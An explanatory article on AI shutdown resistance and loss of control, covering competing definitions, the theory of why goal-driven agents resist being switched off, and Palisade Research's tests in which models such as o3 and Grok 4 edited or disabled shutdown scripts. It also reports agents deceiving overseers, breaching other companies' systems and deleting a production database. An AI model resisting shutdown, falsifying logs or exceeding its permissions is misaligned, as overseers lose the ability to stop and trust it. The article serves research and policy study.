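# AI systems that resist shutdown: whether this is loss of human control, and how public bodies should respond

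## What shutdown resistance and loss of control mean

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that blocks, delays or undermines attempts to switch it off. The term applies whatever the cause, which may be a badly worded instruction, a software fault, a habit left over from training or a plan to keep running. Loss of control is a broader term for a situation in which people can no longer adequately direct, restrain or stop an AI system. Specialists disagree about how much harm it must involve and how long it must last.

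Since 2025 researchers have published tests in which some AI models interfered with attempts to switch them off, and in 2026 AI agents broke restrictions on real computer systems. Some researchers and lawmakers see this as an early loss of human control. Others attribute the test results to unclear instructions and staged scenarios, and the incidents to careless companies.

### Models, agents and ways of switching them off

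An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights over a vast number of examples until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, notes that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

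An AI system consists of one or more models and the software that developers add to make a usable product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window and web access. An agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts and websites, with little or no human oversight. This matters for control because an agent can act through its tools. A chatbot can write "I will not stop", but an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the script that is supposed to stop it.

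People who argue about "switching off" an AI system often mean different things by it. The mildest meaning is ending a process. An operator stops the program that runs one agent, which halts in the middle of its task while the same model goes on serving everybody else. A developer can also withdraw a model from service but keep its weights in storage, so that the company could bring it back. The most drastic step is deleting the weights, which works only if the developer holds every copy. Nobody can be sure of that with an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights. Most shutdown tests concern something close to the first meaning, so an agent that blocks a script from ending its process is resisting something more like closing a program than deleting it.

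*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six escalating responses to an out-of-control system, from monitoring it to cutting off its electricity. Who can act depends on where the system is running. A developer can shut down its own model, but copies may already be running on machines it does not control, in which case the decision passes to a data centre, a network company or a utility.

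A shutdown instruction is a message from a developer or operator telling an AI system to stop or to allow itself to be stopped, whereas a shutdown order is a legal command from a public body to a company. A company may defy a shutdown order even if its AI system obeys every shutdown instruction it receives.

### Three definitions, and a fourth

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the most widely used definitions of loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, for RAND, an American research institute. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The loss does not have to be permanent. The definition depends heavily on the words "adequately" and "potentially" but gives no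 measure for either. Colgan and colleagues adopt it and distinguish loss of control from misuse by a human operator and from ordinary system failure, because both of those have owners whom the authorities can order to act.

The *International AI Safety Report* sets a higher bar for loss of control. One or more general-purpose AI systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. A model that thieves steal and run for their own ends does not meet this definition, because it is still under somebody's control. The glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that this wording left unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly would count. The main text of the 2026 edition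 includes such cases.

Stix and colleagues also propose their own scale, because they found no definition that officials could readily apply. They rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Deviation, the lowest degree, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded Loss of Control covers events that cause great damage and can be contained, though doing so is difficult and may require great sacrifices. Strict Loss of Control is maximally severe and permanent, and its standard example is human extinction.

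The boundaries are based on a review of 130 works, which found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. The line between Deviation and Bounded Loss of Control is about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security set in a 2011 exercise for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event.

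A graded scale usefully ends the all-or-nothing argument, but this one rests on thin material, as its designers partly concede. They could not price persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, which means the 12 scenarios in effect vary along a single line. The scale has no obvious place for an agent that nobody could stop for a month but that did little damage. The least expensive scenario costs about $30 billion, so the Deviation region, where a small real-world incident would belong, is empty.

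The fourth definition is newer and much broader. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published in September 2026 by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies the term "loss of control" to any case in which people have no reliable way to direct, restrain or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. This definition no longer requires harm or permanence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has similar wording.

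### One ignored message

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to delete duplicate files from a shared drive. An employee sees it emptying the wrong folder and types "stop", but the agent continues. Forty seconds later the employee ends the process from a control panel, then spends the afternoon restoring files from a backup.

| Definition | Is it loss of control? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
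| Somani and colleagues | Probably not | Oversight failed briefly, but nothing catastrophic was in prospect |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | Regaining control took one action and cost almost nothing |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, the lowest degree | Some harm, easily contained |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Arguably | The employee could stop the agent but could not direct it by message; one failure may not prove unreliability |

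Stix and colleagues discuss a similar real case, in which a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They conclude that the European wording arguably covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The *International AI Safety Report* wording does not, because regaining control was simple.

Small changes to the invented example can change whether it counts as loss of control. If the folder holds a hospital's only patient records, the RAND definition begins to fit, even though the agent has behaved in the same way. If the agent has first revoked the employee's access and used it to gain a foothold in hundreds of other companies, the cost of recovery approaches the level that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. Every version still counts as shutdown resistance because the system delayed its own shutdown,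 even if only because its software did not read new messages until the current step had finished. Control can also fail without any resistance, for instance if copies of a model are running on machines that nobody can find and no one has been able to send them an instruction.

### Tendencies, capabilities, events and lasting loss

Much of the public disagreement comes from treating evidence of a tendency as proof of a capability, or the reverse. A tendency is what a model does, and how often, under given conditions, while a capability is what it could do. Bengio and colleagues treat the two as separate requirements for loss of control and add a third, a deployment environment that gives the system enough access and permission to do harm.

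A model's ability to escape human control can differ widely from its tendency to try. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The study shows that pressure can produce this behaviour, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models, both now old, on the skills a system would need to copy itself to new computers. They did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly on the other tasks. A model could score highly on every such task without ever attempting one unprompted.

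A real-world incident is a different and stronger kind of evidence, because it shows that tendency, capability and opportunity occurred together at least once. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, said this of an incident in the summer of 2026, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The two statements can be reconciled. People halted the incident, so it probably doesn't count as loss of control under the February definition, though it may well count under the panel's. The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might follow. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a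 sign of safety either.

A lasting inability to regain control is the most serious of these and the one with the least evidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides it further into cases where recovery would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible, because they call for different preparations. If recovery is impossible, the only useful spending is on restricting beforehand what an AI system could attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* contains another graded scale, whose fifth level is a state in which corrective measures no longer work. It also forecasts that loss of control will probably emerge gradually. If so, there may be no single incident that marks when control was lost.

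### Four questions to put to a case

Some of the dispute over definitions dissolves once the facts are clear, and four questions bring out most of the facts that matter.

1. Was there a clear shutdown instruction from someone entitled to give it? Agents take in a great deal of text as they work, some of it from strangers, and an agent that carries on after meeting the word "stop" on a web page is doing its job. If the operator has told it both to finish and to shut down, its carrying on may reflect nothing worse than a contradiction.

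2. Did the system interfere with that instruction, or with the means of stopping or watching it? Carrying on after a message is the weak form. Rewriting a shutdown script or locking out an operator is much stronger. Monitoring belongs here because people cannot stop what they do not know about: Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that supplies its operator with falsified logs for weeks, so that the firm's own checks show nothing wrong.

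3. Did this happen outside a test built to provoke it? Structured testing means deliberate testing in a controlled setting, and it includes red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. It finds real faults. It can also yield a test artefact, a result that the design of the experiment produced and that reflects no lasting tendency of the model. Good behaviour in a test is doubtful evidence as well, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. This evaluation awareness may change what a model does.

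4. Could people still stop it, and how fast? The clock should start at the system's first wrong step, which may come long before anybody notices. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories tightened containment quickly after the summer's incidents, while the ability to detect loss of control lagged behind. An operator who can kill a process in one second gains little from it if three weeks pass before anyone looks.

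The agent on the shared drive received a clear instruction, did nothing to interfere beyond carrying on, was not in a test, and stopped within forty seconds of the message. People could accept all four facts and still disagree about what to call the event.

### Why the label matters

Public alarm depends closely on how incidents are described. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later, he made the stronger claim that we are losing control now, in an interview published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the definition he and colleagues had published in February. Stix and colleagues had warned in 2025 that, without an agreed meaning for the term, people may raise false alarms over lesser events and breed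 scepticism about serious ones.

The label also affects who gets blamed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that talk of "loss of control" presents a company's failure as a technical mystery and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. Their criticism of the panel's emphasis is fair, though the panel did state that the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. An agent can break its restrictions through a security flaw that its developer left in place, and a regulator who investigates only the agent will miss that flaw.

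The choice of definition affects companies and officials more directly. California's reporting law requires developers to report some loss-of-control events, and a proposed US statute, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make interference with shutdown a ground for government intervention. If a reporting duty used the *International AI Safety Report* definition, developers would have to report only once recovery was already extremely costly, which is too late for a warning. Under the UN panel's definition, they could have to report a large number of ignored stop messages.

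Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they urged governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Without that agreement, the response could be delayed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which they expect gentler responses to fail, leaving only the option of cutting the electricity supply. One is that people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

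## The argument that a system with goals will avoid being switched off

Years before anyone ran a shutdown test on an AI model, theorists had argued that capable systems would resist being switched off. They reasoned that a system can rarely finish a task once somebody has turned it off, so a system good at finding ways to finish its tasks will tend to keep itself running. This argument does not assume a survival instinct. Words such as "prefer" and "want" in this literature describe a pattern of choices and imply nothing about feelings.

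### From goals to self-preservation

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection. He defined drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the edited transcript of his conference presentation, illustrates self-protection with a chess-playing robot. If the robot values only chess, it will rate any action that lets people turn it off very poorly, because it can't play chess once it is off.

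Omohundro's case depends on the claim that AI systems able to rewrite their own software will come to resemble the economist's ideal agent. That agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. According to a theorem in economics, any other agent leaves itself open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending resources and ending no better off. Omohundro expected AI systems to remove these flaws when they rewrote their software. Philosophers still disagree about whether the ideal describes real AI systems well.

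The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that some instrumental goals improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For self-preservation the reasoning goes like this:

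1. The system has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. If it is still running later, it can do things then that make success more likely.
3. Shutdown would remove that contribution.
4. The system therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence.
5. A more capable system is more likely to recognise this reason and to find a way of acting on it.

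Bostrom claimed only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions, which leaves room for exceptions. A system whose task ends in the next second gains little by running longer. Software that can easily copy itself may also have little reason to protect any particular copy, and Bostrom thought such a system would care more about keeping its goals intact. On that view, it should resist retraining that changes its goals more than the shutdown of one copy while identical copies keep running. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. Rational choices were still more likely to favour some kinds of options, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's desires, but this is a weaker result than a rule that nearly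 every system will follow.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 1 and not finishing it at 0, and will certainly finish unless someone stops it. If it does nothing about its off switch, there is a 50% chance that someone will shut it down before it finishes. If it interferes with the switch, the chance falls to 10%.

Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.5, and interfering has an expected value of 0.9. An agent that chooses only by expected value will therefore interfere.

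A penalty for interfering, which might come from training or from a value the agent places on obeying people, reduces the value of interfering to 0.9 minus the penalty. The two options tie at a penalty of 0.4, and at anything higher the agent leaves the switch alone. This threshold equals the fall in the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task, so a task worth 10 would need a penalty of more than 4. If the penalty applies only when someone catches the agent, and that happens half the time, the threshold for the original task doubles to 0.8.

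By the same calculation, protecting the off switch could deter the agent from interfering with it, without changing the agent's goals. If interfering lowers the chance of shutdown only from 50% to 49%, the gain is 0.01, and almost any drawback to interfering will outweigh it. A public body can also check who controls an off switch far more easily than it can check a neural network's goals.

### Thornley's theorem

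In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Thornley replaced the informal argument with proofs. The problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, trivially meets the first two requirements because it does not know that people could turn it off and could not stop them if it did. Thornley is concerned with agents that know about the button and can act on that knowledge.

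The first of three theorems holds that an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing when it can. The theorem also holds that an agent that prefers what will happen if the button is pressed will try to get it pressed.

The proof requires six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
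- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It does not mind how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It is indifferent to tampering as such, so that two histories rank equally if they differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.

The simplified setting also assumes that tampering changes only the chance that the button is pressed, which amounts to setting the penalty in the worked example to zero. Most of the later debate has been about this assumption.

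A second theorem addresses whether useful agents will care about the button, which the first leaves open. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer whenever it compares two runs of the same length. There are six possible short runs, with zero to five facts discovered, and six long runs with the same range. If the agent can rank any two outcomes, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. It has a preference in at least 30 pairings, and so a possible motive to influence the button.

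The time and effort that tampering takes may not deter a useful agent, because a useful agent has to be patient. Under the assumptions of Thornley's third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first. It will then also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

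The obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike tampering, would break the sixth assumption, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block a button might still hide its behaviour, talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or make a copy of itself that ignores the real one. The dislike might also be too weak. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to restrain the agent while its task is worth 1. If the agent later meets a task worth 2, the gain from interfering rises to 0.8, which exceeds the penalty. A regulator who saw the training succeed on low-value tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that it would work on high-value ones.

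### A machine that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches the opposite result with a different model, in which a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

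Suppose a robot can take an action that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1 to the human. Only the human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth half of +2 plus half of −1, which is 0.5.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 1, because the human allows the action when it is worth +2 and presses the switch when it would be worth −1.

Deferring to the human is worth 0.5 more than acting at once. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. If a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead, the result would give the robot no such information. Waiting would then be worth only 0.25, and the robot would do better to act at once.

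Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. The table keeps the same payoffs but varies how confident the robot is that the action is worth +2. The last column assumes the human chooses wrongly at a fixed rate. This is cruder than the original paper's assumption that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise.

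| Robot's confidence in +2 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.80 | about 5% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | about 0.5% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what a human wants gains nothing by deferring to them. If the human never errs, the robot is indifferent between deferring and acting on its own judgement, and if there is any chance that the human will make a mistake, it prefers to act. Sometimes that is the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. But a system that is confident and wrong will apply the same reasoning to an adult engineer.

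Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what the human wants, because the robot would then be useless. In the game, the human is also the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

Later work has found more gaps. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an uncertain system might place no value on learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it what people prefer. Garber and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a human and an AI that each know things the other does not. They found that, surprisingly, letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the AI defer less.

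The game therefore shows that a system with the right kind of uncertainty can pursue goals without resisting shutdown. It is not evidence that any company has built such a system.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad published two critiques of the theory in 2026. People who doubt that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, often say that somebody would switch it off first. The theory is the standard reply, but Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it cannot answer these doubts without substantial further assumptions.

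One assumption missing from the argument is about what else the system values. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would serve many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise care about both finishing its task and respecting people's wishes. After weighing these goals, it might accept being switched off even if staying on would help it finish the task.

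This is a good objection to the short version of Bostrom's argument, which moves quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. It has less force against Thornley, whose theorem concerns the agent's overall ranking of outcomes once all its goals are taken into account. In the worked example, respect for people's wishes is one source of the penalty. The result depends on whether the penalty exceeds 0.4, and Thornley argues that nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to know whether it does.

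Thorstad gives a separate answer to Thornley, using the example of a dog that picks up something on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may do harm, as in the off-switch game. For an agent that cares about human wishes, tampering after a request is also worse than tampering without one, so the sixth assumption no longer holds.

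The best reply is that an agent that would obey a shutdown request may still have a reason to keep people from making one, for instance by hiding whatever would alarm them. Similarly, a dog that swallows something before its owner can tell it to drop it has not disobeyed. Thorstad's statement of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, but the example of the obedient dog shows only obedience to a request already made.

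Thorstad also argues that a system that resists shutdown in some situations may not resist in others. It may carry on with a set of maths problems but stop when continuing would kill people, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have. Thorstad does not expect critics to deny that some current systems sometimes resist shutdown, or that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. The disagreement is about whether such resistance would lead to catastrophe.

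That step does need more support than the theory provides. But people would most need an off switch when they had noticed a danger that the system had missed or discounted, and the system's dislike of catastrophe would not help if it did not believe their warning. Most public bodies also act on harms far less severe than extinction. A regulator would be seriously concerned if an agent corrupted a hospital's records while delaying its own shutdown, and Thorstad's argument gives no reason to think this unlikely.

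Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), whose work Thorstad discusses, assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that would have earned the top score in training. In a situation the agent has never met, far more of those sets can favour carrying on than shutting down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained systems generalise. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. This seems right as a criticism of the theorem. Thorstad still accepts the related worry that training may include too few shutdown requests, and agrees that including more would make systems safer. Public bodies could act on this now by asking developers how much training their models receive in responding to shutdown requests.

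### What a remedy would cost

Thorstad's last objection is that misjudging the problem leads people to put a lot of resources into remedies. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested one remedy, building on Thornley's proposals. They trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs while still doing well within a run of any given length. In small grid worlds, the agents could collect coins and press a button that postponed their shutdown. After training, they came close to making each possible run length equally likely, and they collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

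Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent postpones shutdown and collects 100, while the neutral agent postpones it only half the time and averages 50.5. The loss grows with the long run's yield. Similarly, an agent doing medical research would be indifferent to an extra week in which it could finish the work.

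Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and Thornstad accepts that some safety measures are worth their drawbacks. The experiment shows that training can weaken a preference for longer runs, at least in a very simple environment. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on the job. It is acceptable for an agent that sorts photographs to be neutral about when it stops, and perhaps also for one with access to a power grid, where losing some output is better than having an operator who cannot halt the agent. Thornley also worries that if safe agents are much less useful, developers may choose to build the more useful ones. A voluntary standard would do little to prevent this.

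### Where Bengio, Russell and LeCun stand

Thorstad lists Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, among the leading researchers who have voiced significant concern about existential risk from AI. Bengio went further in 2026, when he told The Korea Times that people are already losing control.

Russell wrote the argument's best-known slogan, that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and developed much of the answer to it. He wrote "The Off-Switch Game" with three co-authors. In Scientific American in 2016, he proposed that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that it should learn about them from people's choices. He thinks the danger comes from giving a machine a fixed objective that it treats as certainly correct, and that a different design could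 avoid this.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, is a prominent sceptic of this argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with him, when he led AI research at Facebook, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. Omohundro had heard this objection for years. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) answers that a goal of playing good chess is enough to give a system a reason to resist.

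LeCun and Russell agree that a machine has no inborn wish to live, but they disagree about whether giving it a job can produce, as a by-product, something that works like one. Nobody deliberately programmed self-preservation into the models in Palisade Research's shutdown tests or Anthropic's blackmail test, so those models' behaviour is directly relevant to the disagreement.

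## Palisade Research's shutdown tests and the dispute over unclear instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave several models easy maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that their computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown and carried on with the maths. Researchers at Google DeepMind then reworded the instructions, and the models they tested no longer interfered with the shutdown. Both groups accept that the models interfered in the original tests, but they disagree about how much of this to attribute to the models and how much to the instructions.

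### How the test worked

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google. Each trial ran in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other machines. The model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, running a small program to fetch each one. After a few problems, it received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down.

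A compliant model made the request anyway, which triggered the shutdown and left the maths unfinished. A resisting model tampered with the shutdown script, the short file of commands that would carry out the shutdown, before collecting more problems. Some models edited the script, while others disabled it or replaced it with a dummy. Grok 4, then xAI's leading model, also checked that its tampering had worked, according to the news site ScienceAlert.

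Palisade counted only successful interference as resistance. It recorded a model that tried to block the shutdown and failed as compliant, so the published rates may understate how often models tried.

Palisade's earlier report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), first drew attention with its finding that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. Nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown in those runs, so it had removed an obstacle to its task without disobeying anyone.

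### What the wording changed

ScienceAlert reported that 8 of the 13 models in the full study interfered at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary of the data, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 95% of trials. Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never interfered unless the researchers told them to avoid shutdown. Grok 3 and Grok 4 come from the same company, so the behaviour can appear between one version of a model and the next.

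The researchers then added a plain instruction to allow the shutdown. Six models still interfered at least once, but most of the rates fell sharply, to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%, and most of the later argument about wording is about this one model.

The position of an instruction matters as well as its wording. Developers put their standing instructions in the system prompt, and users put their requests in the user prompt. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow the developer when the two conflict. The table shows how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown under each condition.

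| Instruction to allow shutdown | Position | Grok 4 resisted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6% | 91–94% |
| Plain | User prompt | 72% | 69–75% |
| Applies even if the task is unfinished | User prompt | 67% | 64–70% |
| Takes priority over any other instruction | User prompt | 2% | 1–3% |
| Moved to the developer's field | System prompt | 97% | 96–98% |

Schlatter and colleagues give the last interval in their abstract, and the others are calculated from 1,000 trials per condition. Extending the instruction to unfinished tasks reduced resistance by five percentage points, barely more than chance could produce. Ranking shutdown above everything else nearly ended the behaviour, but it still occurred in 2% of runs, or about 20 in 1,000.

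The 97% resistance rate quoted in headlines came from moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* links the rise from 93% to 97% to stricter wording, but that is hard to reconcile with the same model resisting only 2% of the time when the strictest wording was in the user prompt. Readers told only that the model resisted 97% of the time "despite an explicit instruction" will miss this lower result.

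The same caution applies to the finding that codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite an instruction that covered unfinished tasks. Palisade had by then made several small changes to its set-up that increased resistance. Moving the instruction to the system prompt had the largest effect of these.

Some OpenAI models justified interfering with shutdown by claiming that the developer's instructions outranked the user's request to allow it. But the same models interfered more often when the developer's instructions (the system prompt) contained that request, and nobody has explained why. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* says the justification was probably a rationalisation after the fact, which seems right.

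In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) concludes that instructions alone cannot guarantee that an AI system will stop, however firmly a developer words them. The conclusion is sound, but Perez supports it with the system-prompt result, which concerns where the instruction was placed rather than how firmly it was worded. Firmer wording reduced Grok 4's interference with shutdown to 2% of tests, and that remaining 2% is better evidence for a separate safeguard. If a company stopped its agents 10,000 times a day and they interfered at the same rate, they would interfere with 200 of those stops.

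### The rerun at Google DeepMind

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describe a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rebuilt the environment from transcripts Palisade had released. They also used a stricter measure of compliance, counting Gemini as compliant only if its next action was the request that would shut the computer down.

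With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. Compliance rose to 84% when the researchers warned it that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, and to 100% when they added that this instruction took precedence over all others.

In the other 93% of episodes, Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early, save its results or read the script rather than sabotage the shutdown, much as a person might if a computer were about to restart. After the warning, Gemini did try to disable the shutdown in some of the remaining 16% of episodes.

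The last wording ranked shutdown above the maths and also told Gemini to comply by continuing to request problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes took no action, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, and their strict measure counted that as a failure. Part of the gain from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting this misunderstanding.

They then told Gemini that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and it still complied in all 1,000 episodes. Under both clarified wordings, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. In a control experiment, the shutdown instruction came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time without clarification. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500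 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, the write-up of a one-week student project, tested whether DeepMind's wording would also prevent resistance in Palisade's own environment. Using Palisade's code and original wording, the project found that o4-mini resisted shutdown in 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8–22%). Palisade had reported 23.4% (20.9–26.1%) for the same model and wording. With DeepMind's wording, o4-mini resisted in none of 100 runs, so DeepMind's result is unlikely to have come from its rebuilt environment. Neither project tried the new wording on Grok 4, the model on which it would have been most informative.

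### Palisade's reply, and how unclear the instructions were

Palisade replied that it had never attributed the models' resistance to a will to survive, but had raised this as one hypothesis and thought it mostly a poor explanation. In an update that Live Science quotes, its researchers accepted that unclear instructions might contribute but wrote that these "can't be the whole explanation", because some models still interfered after being told to put shutdown first.

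Google DeepMind researchers responded by testing Palisade's clarified wordings in their own environment, and found them less effective than the wordings they had written themselves. They took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily, perhaps too heavily, on phrasing, and that the environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival.

A long enough search through prompts will produce almost any behaviour, so it also matters how much searching a result took. Palisade has said that it found the resistance in roughly the second set-up it tried. If so, the behaviour did not take thousands of attempts to produce, though its frequency outside such set-ups remains unknown.

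Palisade's original instructions were unclear because they set a task and announced an event that would prevent it, without specifying which mattered more. The plain instruction to allow shutdown also left some doubt. But Palisade also told models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which explicitly settles the conflict. One reader of the DeepMind post compared it to a maths quiz at which the teacher tells pupils to let anyone who comes for their pen take it, an instruction that few pupils would defy by hiding the pen.

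One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison. The problems are trivial and the shutdown notice is sudden and dramatic, so a player might well think the real puzzle is getting around it. Gemini's written reasoning gives this some support. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the noncompliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one. On this account, Gemini understood the instruction but misjudged the situation. Clearer instructions will not always prevent that, because an agent doing real work may also mistake a genuine emergency for a test.

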